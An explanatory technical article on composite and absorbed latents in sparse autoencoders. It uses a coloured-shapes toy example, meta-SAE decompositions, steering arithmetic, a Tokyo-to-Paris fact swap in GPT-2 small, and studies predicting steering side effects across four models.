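# How composite latents distort steering, circuit analysis and feature counts in sparse autoencoders

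## What a composite latent is and how one is detected

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. For every token (a word or piece of a word), each layer of a language model produces a long vector of numbers called activations. A single entry in this vector seldom has a clear meaning because it tends to respond to several unrelated things. The most common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting those directions overlap a little. Researchers use SAEs to try to recover these directions. An SAE rebuilds each activation vector from a few units in a large dictionary, and researchers treat each unit as one concept that they can count, search for, trace through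 the model or use to change the model's behaviour.

A composite latent stands for several concepts that tend to occur together, such as "blue" and "square", even though the model may well represent them separately. Composites are easy to overlook because researchers usually check an SAE by looking for latents with a clear meaning, and a latent for blue squares has one.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

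Let x be the activation vector for one token. An SAE computes two things from it:

f = σ(Ex + c)

x̂ = Df + b

The first line is the encoder. The matrix E has one row for each unit of the dictionary, c holds a fixed bias for each unit, and σ is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result f lists one non-negative value per unit, and nearly all of these values are zero on any given token. The second line is the decoder. Each column of D is one unit's decoder direction in activation space, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its unit's value, plus a fixed vector b. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call each unit, with its encoder row and decoder column, a "latent". A latent fires, or is active, when its value is above zero.

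Training adjusts E, D, c and b to make the following loss small on average over a large body of text:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. In the classic design, S(f) is the L1 norm, which for non-negative values is their sum. Other designs, such as TopK and BatchTopK, keep only the largest values and set the rest to zero. Researchers who use the L1 penalty commonly fix every decoder direction at length one. Otherwise, training could halve the values in f and double the directions in D, which would shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

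Leask and colleagues trained one SAE with 49,152 latents on GPT-2 small, an early and much studied OpenAI language model. About 42 of those latents are active on an average token.

### Six latents or nine

A latent is part of the SAE, whereas a feature is a concept that the model itself represents, whether or not any tool has found it. Researchers hope that latents match features one to one, and they have often supported this by showing that latents are monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one coherent thing. But a monosemantic latent may not be atomic, as Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*. A latent for red triangles is monosemantic because "red triangle" is one coherent thing, but it can be split into "red" and "triangle". An atomic latent stands for one feature and can't be usefully divided further, whereas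 the decoder direction of a composite latent combines several features that the dictionary could have represented separately.

Anthropic's *Distributed Representations* (2023) borrowed the example of coloured shapes from Thorpe, who used it in 1989 to compare ways neurons might encode objects. Suppose a model represents three colours (red, green, blue) and three shapes (circle, square, triangle) as six orthogonal unit vectors. Every input is one coloured shape, so the activation for a blue square is the vector blue + square. If the decoder bias b is zero, two dictionaries reconstruct all nine possible inputs without error.

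| Dictionary | Latents active on a blue square | Their values | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six atomic latents | "blue" and "square" | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Nine composite latents | "blue square" | √2 | about 1.41 |

The decoder direction of the "blue square" latent is (blue + square)/√2, where dividing by √2 gives it unit length. The latent must not activate on a blue triangle, which has only one of the two features. With an encoder row of √2(blue + square) and a bias of −√2, its activation is √2 on a blue square and exactly zero on a blue triangle or a red square.

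Both dictionaries reconstruct equally well, but the one with nine latents has a lower sparsity penalty. One active latent adds less to the penalty than two, whether the penalty counts active latents or sums their values. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives the general form of this argument for the L1 penalty. Wherever two latents with different directions fire on one input, a single latent pointing straight at that input could produce the same reconstruction with a lower penalty. A dictionary of unlimited size therefore ends up with a latent for every data point, or for every ray on which data points lie.

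Real dictionaries have a limited number of latents, and composites can quickly use them up. Representing every combination of three colours and three shapes takes nine composites or six atoms, but with a hundred of each it takes 10,000 composites or 200 atoms. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, therefore expected SAEs to return to the separate features as the number of possible pairs grew, though they tested only two pairs of features. A large dictionary would probably contain composites for combinations that occur often in the training text and more elementary latents for the rest.

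A composite latent also differs from a polysemantic one. A composite latent fires when two features, such as blue and square, are both present, while a polysemantic latent fires on either of two unrelated things. For example, *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) found a latent in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B model that fired on both baked cookies and browser cookies. Levinson treats both cases as "blending", but they lead to different mistakes, and only the polysemantic latent is likely to be recognizable from the texts on which it fires.

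### Absorption

In the example so far, colour and shape vary freely. Now suppose that every triangle is blue, while circles and squares still come in all three colours. Even a dictionary of six latents can then lower the penalty for a blue triangle from 2 to about 1.41. Its "triangle" latent takes the direction (blue + triangle)/√2, and its "blue" latent stays inactive whenever a triangle is present.

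*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this pattern feature absorption. It arises when a specific feature (the child) is present only if a general one (the parent) is present too. The child's latent carries the parent's direction as well as its own, and the parent's latent does not fire where the child occurs. For example, the word "short" always begins with S. A latent for "short" also writes the "starts with S" direction, and the latent that seems to track words starting with S does not fire on "short".

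Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features on perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space and an SAE with four latents. Feature 0 was present in 25% of the samples and each of the others in 5%. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. They then made feature 1 occur only alongside feature 0, without changing its overall frequency. The decoder direction of latent 1 became a sum of features 0 and 1, latent 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the two independent features were unaffected. Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this kind of hierarchy, and found it in real language models by looking at the first letters of words.

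Absorption is thus a special case of a composite latent, and it is more misleading in one respect because the latent's natural label leaves out one of its parts. The encoder of the "blue square" latent responds to the conjunction, so anyone who reads its firing examples can see and name both parts. The encoder of the absorbing "triangle" latent responds to triangles, so its natural label is "triangle", even though its decoder also adds blue. A person who knew that all triangles in the data were blue might guess this, but real data is seldom that simple.

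The lack of overlap between general and specific latents in absorption follows from the training objective alone, so it is not evidence about how a model organises its concepts. Dorrell derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet, and one of them is that no latent may fire only while another is firing. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both a "labrador" latent and a "dog" latent that fires on all dogs, however the model represents dogs. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE for GPT-2 small, on the kind of text used for training, and found none that violated the condition.

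### The meta-SAE

A composite latent's firing examples can look flawless, so a test for one has to examine its decoder direction instead. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues proposed doing this with a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, and Leask and colleagues later described the method at greater length.

The researchers train a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a finished SAE, one vector per latent, without using any text or activations. The meta-SAE has its own encoder, decoder and dictionary, and its units are called meta-latents. It is trained to reconstruct each decoder direction from a few meta-latents. Because its dictionary is much smaller than the number of directions, it cannot give every direction its own meta-latent, and it reconstructs them well only if many latents share the same parts.

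In the coloured-shapes example, a meta-SAE with six meta-latents, two of them active at a time, recovers the six original directions exactly from the nine composite directions. It can decompose "blue square" into 0.71 blue + 0.71 square, and the other eight composites in the same way.

Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on the decoder directions of the GPT-2 small SAE with 49,152 latents. They used a BatchTopK meta-SAE, which fixes the average number of active meta-latents per latent, here about four, but lets some latents use more than others. It explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions.

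GPT-4o-mini was used to test whether the parts meant anything. It first described each latent from the texts on which the latent fires, then described each meta-latent by what the latents that use it have in common. Finally, it was given only the descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and had to choose that latent's description from five options, four of which belonged to random latents. It chose correctly for 73% of the 1,000 latents tested, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

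The best-known result concerns a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues list six meta-latents for it:

| Meta-latent | Value |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

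Other examples are similar, though the researchers call them slightly cherry-picked. A latent for rugby splits into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R, and terms for activities or processes. A latent for the Android operating system splits into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

These lists mix different kinds of ingredient. Being a scientist is a property of Einstein, while the capital E belongs to his written name. Californian cities are not a property of Android, and presumably appear in its list because texts about technology companies mention them. Electricity is an odd ingredient for a physicist known for relativity, and Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues suggest that relativity and quantum mechanics are rarer in the data. The decompositions seem to reflect what appears with a concept in text at least as much as what the concept consists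 of.

### How far the decomposition can be trusted

The reconstruction leaves about 45% of the variance unexplained. In the Einstein case, if the six meta-latents were orthogonal unit vectors, the listed values would account for only about 37% of the direction's squared length (ignoring the meta-SAE's bias). Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that Einstein is more than the sum of these meta-latents. The remainder could be something specific to Einstein, or it could consist of further parts that this meta-SAE missed.

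The 55% is not necessarily an artefact. A meta-SAE could explain some variance by copying a few of the directions it receives and ignoring the others, but with 2,304 meta-latents for 49,152 directions, this would explain only about 5%. The latents of this SAE clearly share a great deal of structure, but that structure may not be composition. The decoder direction for Einstein has a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) of 0.50 with that of a latent for the word "physics", and almost as much, 0.47, with that of a latent for Edison, who is not a component of Einstein. Related latents point in similar directions, and a meta-latent near the middle of a group of them can explain part of every member without being a component of any.

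A reader of the original post raised a version of this objection, doubting that even an idealised SAE would resist decomposition by a smaller, somewhat lossy meta-SAE if the data contained rare events that the meta-SAE could discard with little error. Another participant replied that an ideal dictionary should have no structure relating its features, which would leave a meta-SAE nothing to find, but was unsure whether such a dictionary was possible or even desirable. Later measurements suggest that it is at least hard to obtain. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced an SAE with nested dictionaries, intended to separate general concepts from specific ones. At the largest dictionary size compared, meta-SAEs a quarter the size of the dictionary explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions, against 55% for a standard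 BatchTopK SAE. The difference is evidence that the measure tracks something real, but 42% is still a lot. Since no one knows what figure a dictionary of true atoms would give, the percentage cannot be read as the share of latents that are composite.

The multiple-choice result is also weaker than it appears. The four wrong answers came from random latents, so a vague hint that the topic is sport would usually be enough to pick out rugby. GPT-4o-mini also wrote each meta-latent's description after seeing the descriptions of the latents that use it, including the one it later had to identify. Besides, SAEs can produce latents with readable labels without being fully trained. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some weights held at or near their random starting values. These scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test,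 against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

The same study is relevant to whether meta-latents are the true parts. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained several types of SAE on them. When all features were equally frequent, the BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but closely recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. The meta-SAE for GPT-2 was also a BatchTopK SAE. It was trained on different data, so it may not have failed in the same way, but explaining 55% of the variance does not guarantee that it found the right parts.

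Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues say that they have not found the true atoms of the model's computation, and that meta-latents may be about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same small size, which they resemble. A meta-SAE can learn common combinations just as an SAE can, and if its dictionary were as large as the one it analyses, it would learn the same latents again. Their post also examines only one SAE, at one layer of one small model, and the researchers could not identify a meaning for the most frequent meta-latent, which is active on 2% of all latents.

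### Whether the model uses the conjunction

Even if all these doubts were settled and a decoder direction split exactly into "blue" and "square", we still wouldn't know whether the model itself uses the conjunction.

Two models can share an SAE, with the same composite latents and meta-latents, even if only one of them uses the conjunction "blue square". Suppose a neuron in a later layer of the first model adds the activations along the blue and square directions, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. It outputs 1 for a blue square and 0 for every other coloured shape. In the second model, the corresponding neuron reads only the blue direction and outputs 1 for anything blue. Both models can still have the same nine activation vectors at the layer where the SAE operates, so the same SAE fits both.

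*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a January 2025 post from Apollo Research, makes the general point with a similar example of two colours and two shapes. It distinguishes features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in the vectors, from features of the model, which later layers use. An SAE trained only on one layer's activations cannot distinguish the two.

The same difficulty arose in the toy experiments of Anders, Neo and colleagues, where the SAEs mostly learned diagonal directions that combined two features. Even when 75% of the inputs contained only one feature, the SAEs did not reliably find the separate features. Commenters objected that these features counted as "true" only because the experimenters had chosen to describe the data with them. They argued that the same vectors could equally well have been built from other axes, and that the diagonals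 were the more natural axes in the first dataset. One of the authors accepted this for the first dataset, but held that learning a different set of axes is still a problem in language models, because the aim there is to find the features the model really has.

A model can also use both descriptions at once. In *The features a model thinks in*, Lucius Bushnaq imagines a model that represents a thousand animals in a space of only fifty dimensions, which correspond to attributes such as size and furriness. "Elephant" is then a particular combination of attributes. Some of the model's circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read size by itself, and may apply it to houses or economies as well. Critics replied that an elephant with no direction apart from its attributes is just a bundle of them, so the attributes are the real units and a dictionary should learn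 those. Bushnaq answered that describing an elephant-specific circuit through attributes would turn it into a tangle of fifty connections. The critics have a point that such a model could not represent the animal separately from its usual properties. Both sides agreed that "elephant" decomposes completely, but this did not resolve the dispute.

Levinson, who tries to train composites away, also accepts that a latent for Einstein may be a good use of a dictionary entry, and that latents can share a direction because of real structure in the data. Judging a given case requires knowing what the later layers do with the direction. A meta-SAE cannot show this because its only input is decoder directions. Intervening on the model can, at least in part, and Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues made an informal start by using meta-latents to swap some of GPT-2's facts about Tokyo for facts about Paris.

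## What happens when a composite latent is used to steer

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its output. If a latent stands for blue, pushing the activations along its decoder direction should make the model treat things as blue. If the latent is a composite, the push also adds the other features mixed into that direction. The coloured shapes example is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how much of those features the push adds.

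### Adding a direction and clamping a latent

The simplest way to steer is to add a multiple of the latent's decoder direction d to the activation vector at every token:

x′ = x + αd

The number α sets the strength of steering, and a negative α reverses its direction. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes its experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet this way.

The alternative is to clamp the latent, which means fixing its value at some number v whatever the input. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the procedure. They run the SAE and keep its reconstruction error, x − x̂. They then replace the latent's value f with v, decode, and add the error back. Only one term of the reconstruction has changed, so the result is

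x′ = x + (v − f)d

Clamping therefore changes activations along the same direction as adding does, but by an amount that varies from token to token. It adds the full vd where the latent is inactive and nothing where the latent already has the value v. Setting v to zero removes the latent's contribution where it is active and has no effect elsewhere.

### How much else moves

Suppose d has length one and combines several orthonormal features, that is, perpendicular directions of length one:

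d = β₁u₁ + β₂u₂ + β₃u₃ + …

Let u₁ be the target, the feature that the person steering wants to change. Adding αd moves the activation by αβ₁ along the target. It also adds α(β₂u₂ + β₃u₃ + …). Since the squares of all the βs sum to one, this second part has length α√(1 − β₁²). For each unit of intended change, everything else therefore moves by

√(1 − β₁²) / β₁

The strength α has cancelled out. Steering more gently makes the side shift smaller, but it shrinks the intended shift in the same proportion.

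For the "blue square" latent, β₁ is 1/√2, so square moves as far as blue. With β₁ = 0.8, the target moves by 0.8α and the rest by 0.6α, or 0.75 times as far. Even with β₁ = 0.95, the rest moves about a third as far as the target.

These ratios are large for directions that most people would call similar. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes, they treated two latents as carrying similar information if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. That threshold may be reasonable for matching dictionaries, but steering with a latent at 0.7 similarity to the intended direction moves activations slightly farther sideways than in that direction. The Einstein latent would be much worse for making text more scientific. Its "science and scientists" meta-latent has a value of 0.31, so if the parts were orthonormal, steering with the Einstein latent would move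 activations about three times as far along the other parts combined as along the science direction.

A side shift of a given size can affect the model differently depending on how it is divided among features and what later layers compute. With β₁ = 0.8, the remaining 0.6α could be one feature moving by 0.6α or nine features moving by 0.2α each, and nine small changes might have no effect on later layers. Adding √2 times the "blue square" direction to a red circle produces red + blue + circle + square, a combination that never occurs in the data. A later neuron that fires only when blue and square are both present will now fire, although it wouldn't have if only blue had been added. A neuron that depends only on blue will respond the same way in both cases.

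### Features that overlap

If the superposition hypothesis is right, real features are not all perpendicular. The general form uses the reading along each feature, meaning the dot product of the activation with that feature's unit vector. Adding αd changes the reading along feature uⱼ by

α(d · uⱼ) = α(β₁ u₁·uⱼ + β₂ u₂·uⱼ + …)

The formula for the side shift still holds if the cosine similarity d · u₁ replaces β₁. Steering changes the target's reading by α(d · u₁), and the part of the steering vector perpendicular to u₁ has length α√(1 − (d · u₁)²).

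When features overlap, steering with even an atomic latent has side effects. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) points out that if two decoder directions have cosine similarity c, adding α times one of them also shifts the other by about αc. Suppose blue and square have a cosine of 0.2. An atomic "blue" latent then moves square's reading by 0.2 for every unit it moves blue's. An equal mixture of the two moves square's reading by a full unit, of which only 0.8 is due to the latent being composite.

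Khan and colleagues found indirect signs of this overlap in real models. They measured how strongly they had to push each latent to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. Latents whose decoder directions had close neighbours tended to need a weaker push. The rank correlation between closeness and required strength reached −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B, but was only −0.29 at the same layer of the 2B model. They suggest that the push also acts along neighbouring directions that promote refusal. They left side effects for later work, so the result doesn't show whether steering with these latents also changes other behaviour.

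### Why suppression fails differently

Suppose someone wants to remove blue but has only the nine composite latents. Clamping the "blue square" latent to zero on a blue square removes the shape as well as the colour, leaving nothing. On a blue circle, that latent is already at zero, so clamping it has no effect and the blue stays. Amplifying the latent adds both blue and square everywhere.

Other ways of suppressing the latent trade these errors for new ones:

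| Operation, with d the "blue square" direction | Blue square | Blue circle | Red square |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | blue + square | blue + circle | red + square |
| Clamp the latent to zero | 0 | blue + circle | red + square |
| Subtract √2d from every input | 0 | circle − square | red − blue |
| Project out d | 0 | ½ blue + circle − ½ square | red + ½ square − ½ blue |
| Project out blue itself | square | circle | red + square |

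Subtracting the direction everywhere removes the blue from a blue circle, but also leaves a negative amount of square in it. It also erases the shape of a red square, which had no blue to remove. Projection removes the part of the activation along d, which takes away only half the blue from a blue circle. The last row shows the intended result, which requires the blue direction itself. Clamping all three blue composites to zero would affect every blue object, but would remove its shape as well as its colour.

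Anthropic warns that adding directions may put a model into states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for it. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), subtracting one latent's direction at a strength of 1,000 made a Qwen model's activations 1.57 times as long on average. Anthropic mentions alternatives it had not explored, including projection, rescaling latents that are already active, and changing one latent only when another is active. Rescaling, like clamping to zero, has no effect on inactive latents. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that control robots, explains that multiplying an inactive latent by any factor leaves it inactive, whereas adding a vector can introduce a concept from outside the set of latents that fire on that input.

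Absorption makes this gap harder to notice. In the variant of the example where every triangle is blue, the dictionary has a "blue" latent whose decoder direction is purely blue. Amplifying this latent works as intended. Clamping it to zero removes blue from circles and squares but not from triangles, because the "triangle" latent supplies their colour. Someone who tested the intervention only on circles and squares would conclude that it had worked.

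The difference between amplifying and suppressing also appears in a real model. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that Gemma 3 4B adopts, first tried deleting single latents. This rarely changed the behaviour each latent was known to be tied to, so the study pushed along decoder directions instead. The paper gives two reasons why deletion failed. Other latents may carry the same concept, as in the coloured-shapes example. The model also attends to the same information at several tokens, so it can recompute at one position what was removed at another. The second problem would remain even with a perfect dictionary, so a failed deletion is not by itself evidence of composites.

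### What combinations of composites can recover

Several composites together can sometimes do what one cannot. Take the "blue square" direction, subtract the "red square" direction, and multiply by √2:

(blue + square) − (red + square) = blue − red

The shape cancels, leaving blue − red. Adding this vector to a red circle gives exactly a blue circle, even though both latents represent squares. Adding it to a green circle gives green + blue − red + circle, so this method works only if you know the original colour.

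No weighted sum of the nine composite latents gives blue alone, because each latent contains equal amounts of colour and shape. In any such sum, the colour coefficients and the shape coefficients must have the same total. "Blue minus red" can be built because both totals are zero, but "blue" can't, because its colour total is one and its shape total is zero. This constraint confines the nine directions to a five-dimensional subspace, while the six atomic latents span all six dimensions.

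Combinations of composites can get fairly close to steering blue alone. Adding the three blue composites gives a multiple of 3 blue + circle + square + triangle, which lowers the side shift from 1 to 0.58 of the target shift. The best direction available in the five dimensions lowers it to 0.45. The sum of the three blue composites also pushes all shapes equally, so it will not change which shape later layers identify if they compare the three readings. Subtracting a suitable share of all nine composites removes the shapes and leaves 2 blue − red − green, which means "blue rather than another colour".

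Suppression improves in the same way. The nine directions can turn a blue square into a square with equal thirds of red, green and blue, but not into a square with no colour. This limit may matter little, since every object in the training data has exactly one colour.

Some researchers steer with combinations of latents. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* adds the unit directions of several latents at a common strength. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for changing models through their internals, describes a weighted sum of the latents that distinguish text rich in a concept from neutral text. Summing latents dilutes the parts on which they differ but keeps any unwanted part they share. Removing that shared part requires giving some latents negative weights.

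The SAE's encoder can't reliably find those weights, because its output is never negative. With the encoder from the coloured-shapes example, the vector blue − red activates none of the nine latents, although a difference of two of them reproduces it exactly. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found the same problem in Gemma 2 2B. They built a vector for corrigibility (willingness to be corrected) by subtracting activations on one set of answers from activations on the opposite set. Of the latents that fired on either set, 51.2% fired more strongly on the subtracted set, which suggests that much of the vector needs negative weights. When they passed the vector through the SAE, four of its five most active latents were also among the top five for a vector of zeros, so the result mostly reflected the encoder's fixed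 biases.

Composite directions are a problem for steering even when they don't come from an SAE. Subtracting one average activation from another can leave a direction that mixes concepts. If every triangle in the data is blue, the average activation for blue objects minus the average for objects of another colour contains some triangle as well as blue. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, treat these steering vectors as composites and train a small SAE to split them.

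The missing sixth dimension, by contrast, is mostly specific to this example. A single atomic "square" latent would restore it, because √2 times the "blue square" direction minus square is blue. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, and the directions of the SAE with 49,152 latents almost certainly span the whole space, so some combination of them would equal any given feature. Finding that combination without already knowing the feature is hard, and a meta-SAE is one way to guess it.

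### Moving Tokyo towards Paris in GPT-2

Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues tested this on facts about cities, using a simplified task from RAVEL, a benchmark for changing one attribute of a thing without changing the others. They chose Tokyo, Paris and Cairo because each city's name, country, language, continent and currency is a single token for GPT-2 small. The model is poor at writing such facts, so they compared the log-probabilities of three possible answers. These are natural logarithms, so a gap of 1 means one answer is about 2.7 times as likely as another.

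The SAE has one latent for Tokyo and one for Paris. In the first intervention, the researchers clamped the Tokyo latent to zero and clamped the Paris latent, at every token, to the value it takes on text about Paris. In the second, they worked inside the decoder direction. They rebuilt the Tokyo direction from its meta-latents while setting some of these to zero, added one of Paris's meta-latents, and rescaled the result to its normal length. The highest value for each attribute is in bold:

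| Attribute | Answer | Unmodified | Latents swapped | Meta-latents swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Japan | **−11.147** | −19.304 | **−12.287** |
| | France | −16.933 | **−9.986** | −13.274 |
| | Egypt | −21.714 | −17.692 | −19.015 |
| Language | Japanese | **−9.563** | −14.137 | −12.210 |
| | French | −16.401 | **−9.859** | **−10.870** |
| | Arabic | −16.496 | −13.126 | −13.947 |
| Continent | Asia | **−12.407** | −14.607 | **−13.135** |
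| | Europe | −14.848 | **−13.308** | −14.380 |
| | Africa | −17.022 | −13.959 | −15.983 |
| Currency | Yen | **−11.197** | −13.241 | −13.270 |
| | Euro | −14.965 | **−12.354** | **−11.496** |
| | Pound | −15.475 | −13.002 | −13.863 |

Swapping the latents changed language, currency, country and continent together, as expected if each latent represents a whole city. Swapping meta-latents changed Tokyo's language to French and its currency to the euro but kept it in Japan and Asia.

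The separation is less clean than it looks from the ranking, because all four attributes moved towards Paris. Japan was about 330 times as likely as France in the unmodified model, but only 2.7 times as likely after the second intervention, a margin of 0.987. Measured by the gap between the Tokyo and Paris answers, country and continent each moved 32% as far as they had in the full swap, language 74% and currency 119%. Only two of these shifts were large enough to reverse the order of the two answers.

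The edited meta-latents also fit the result poorly. Tokyo's direction had four meta-latents: references to cities, names starting with T, references to Japan, and endings such as "-io". The successful edit removed the first three and added a Paris meta-latent for features of Romance-language words, such as accents. Although this removed the "references to Japan" meta-latent, the model still placed Tokyo in Japan. That knowledge must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from other active latents or the reconstruction error, which clamping leaves in place.

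To see what else was possible, the researchers went through all combinations of the two cities' meta-latents. Only four patterns of change came up:

| Attributes that changed | Removed from Tokyo | Added from Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | Nothing | All four meta-latents found only in Paris |
| Currency, language | Cities, T names, Japan | Romance-language features |
| Currency, language, country | Cities, T names, Japan | "-us" substrings |
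| All four | Cities, T names, Japan | French city names and regions |

No edit changed the country alone, or the continent without changing everything else. Each pattern adds one attribute to the one before it, so the edits look more like different strengths of a single swap from Tokyo to Paris than like four separate controls. However, the attributes did not change in the order expected if a weaker version of the full swap moved every log-probability gap in proportion. In that case, the country would change first, at 38% of full strength, and the currency last, at 81%. With meta-latents, the currency changed first and the country third. The meta-latents may therefore offer some control that a weaker swap would not, but log-probabilities need not move in proportion, so the weaker swap would have to be run to check.

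Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues call the experiment an informal case study. It covers three cities and one small model, and they did not check whether the edits damaged the model's performance on anything else. The absolute probabilities are also tiny. If the −11.147 for Japan in the unmodified model is the log probability of the next word, it corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 70,000. The numbers therefore show which of three answers ranks first, but not what GPT-2 would write.

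They also tried combinations until some worked, instead of predicting from the labels which ones would. Some successes match their labels. A meta-latent for Romance-language words changed the language to French, and one for French places moved Tokyo to Europe. But a meta-latent for "-us" substrings moved Tokyo to France while leaving it in Asia, even though "Paris" does not contain that substring. The researchers suggest that Paris is one of the few major capitals with this ending, along with Vilnius and Damascus, but admit that the explanation is unsatisfactory.

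## Side effects measured across many latents, and their other causes

The swap of Tokyo for Paris involved two latents in one small model, too few to show how latents behave in general. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered with 1,200 latents, 300 in each of four models, and tried to predict the side effects from properties available before steering. Duan did not sort the latents into composite and atomic ones, so the results are only indirect evidence about composites. The most relevant measure is crowding, which is how close a latent's decoder direction lies to its nearest neighbours in the dictionary.

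### Stability and collateral spread

The four models were GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with an existing SAE. Duan cut Wikipedia text into 48-token passages and added one latent's decoder direction, at strength 1, to the activations at the last token. The passages for each latent included some on which it fires strongly, some on which it fires weakly or not at all, and some chosen at random.

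Duan measured how consistently each latent changes the output. Steering shifts the logits, the scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token. If Δᵢ is the shift in passage i and Δ̄ is the average shift over all passages, then

stability = average over i of cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)

A stability of 1 means the latent shifts the logits in the same direction in every passage. Another version ignores the sign of each cosine, so exactly opposite shifts also count as consistent.

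Duan measured collateral spread with a second SAE at a later layer, counting how many latents in a fixed panel of its frequently active latents changed by more than 0.05 after the push. The collateral per unit effect is this count divided by the length of the logit shift.

Both measures include changes that are not side effects. Steering with a pure "blue" latent ought to affect later latents for the sky or the sea, and the panel count includes those. The same steering should also favour different words in a sentence about paint than in one about whales, which lowers stability. The second SAE may also have composite latents, so the number of latents that change may differ from the number of concepts that change.

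### Predicting side effects before steering

Duan's predictors included crowding and other properties of the encoder and decoder weights, how often a latent fires together with others, and its direct logit footprint. The footprint is the effect the latent's decoder direction would have on the logits if it skipped the remaining layers. Duan combined the predictors in a regression and tested it on latents that were not used to fit it. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and measured values, and the best single predictor Duan reports for each model.

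| Model | Stability | Collateral count | Strongest single predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.554 | 0.556 | Crowding, with collateral count (0.466) |
| Pythia-70M | 0.590 | 0.613 | Direct logit footprint, with collateral count (0.391) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.396 | 0.381 | Length of the encoder row, with stability (0.350) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.447 | 0.631 | Direct logit footprint, with collateral count (0.464) |

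These correlations, averaged over eight measures of steering behaviour, were about 0.4 higher than those from firing frequency alone in every model except Gemma, where they were 0.19 higher. The version of stability that ignores signs was essentially unpredictable in Gemma, with a correlation of 0.03.

The correlation of 0.466 in GPT-2 means that crowded latents tended to disturb more latents in the later layer. That would be expected if many crowded latents were composites, but the pattern did not hold in other models. On latents left out of the fitting, crowding alone predicted the collateral count with a correlation of 0.43 in GPT-2, 0.17 in Gemma and −0.05 in Pythia.

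The raw count also doesn't correct for latents that have a large effect on everything, including the intended output. Duan corrected for this when predicting stability, and the predictions still held in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama but not in Gemma. For collateral, Duan made the correction in a separate test of whether the predictions could help someone choose latents.

In that test, Duan fitted the regression to some of the latents and used it to rank the rest from "clean" (stable, with little collateral per unit effect) to "messy". Only latents with a middling predicted effect on the output took part, so that the two groups would be comparable. Duan then steered with 25 to 32 latents from each end of the ranking on new passages. Bold marks the pairs that differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons:

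| Model | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral per unit effect, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | **0.610 and 0.538** | **3.486 and 4.010** |
| Pythia-70M | **0.879 and 0.803** | 0.682 and 0.707 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 and 0.214 | **0.433 and 0.450** |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 and 0.212 | **0.209 and 0.281** |

The result was clearest in Llama, where side effects per unit of effect were 26% smaller for the clean latents, although both groups changed the logits by almost exactly the same amount. In GPT-2 the reduction was 13%, but it did not hold under the strictest correction and weakened when Duan doubled the steering strength. In Gemma the reduction was only 4%, the two groups differed slightly in effect size, and the supposedly clean latents were, if anything, less stable.

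Duan also repeated the Llama experiment with a dictionary four times as large. The regression still predicted side effects, but choosing latents by their ranking now improved only stability, and only when the ranking used the direct logit footprint. The model and text were unchanged, so how well this kind of screening works depends partly on the dictionary.

### Why crowding is an indirect sign

In the coloured-shapes example, crowding identifies composites perfectly. The "blue square" direction has a cosine of 0.5 with each of four other composites (the other two blue shapes and the other two squares), whereas the six atomic directions are all perpendicular to each other.

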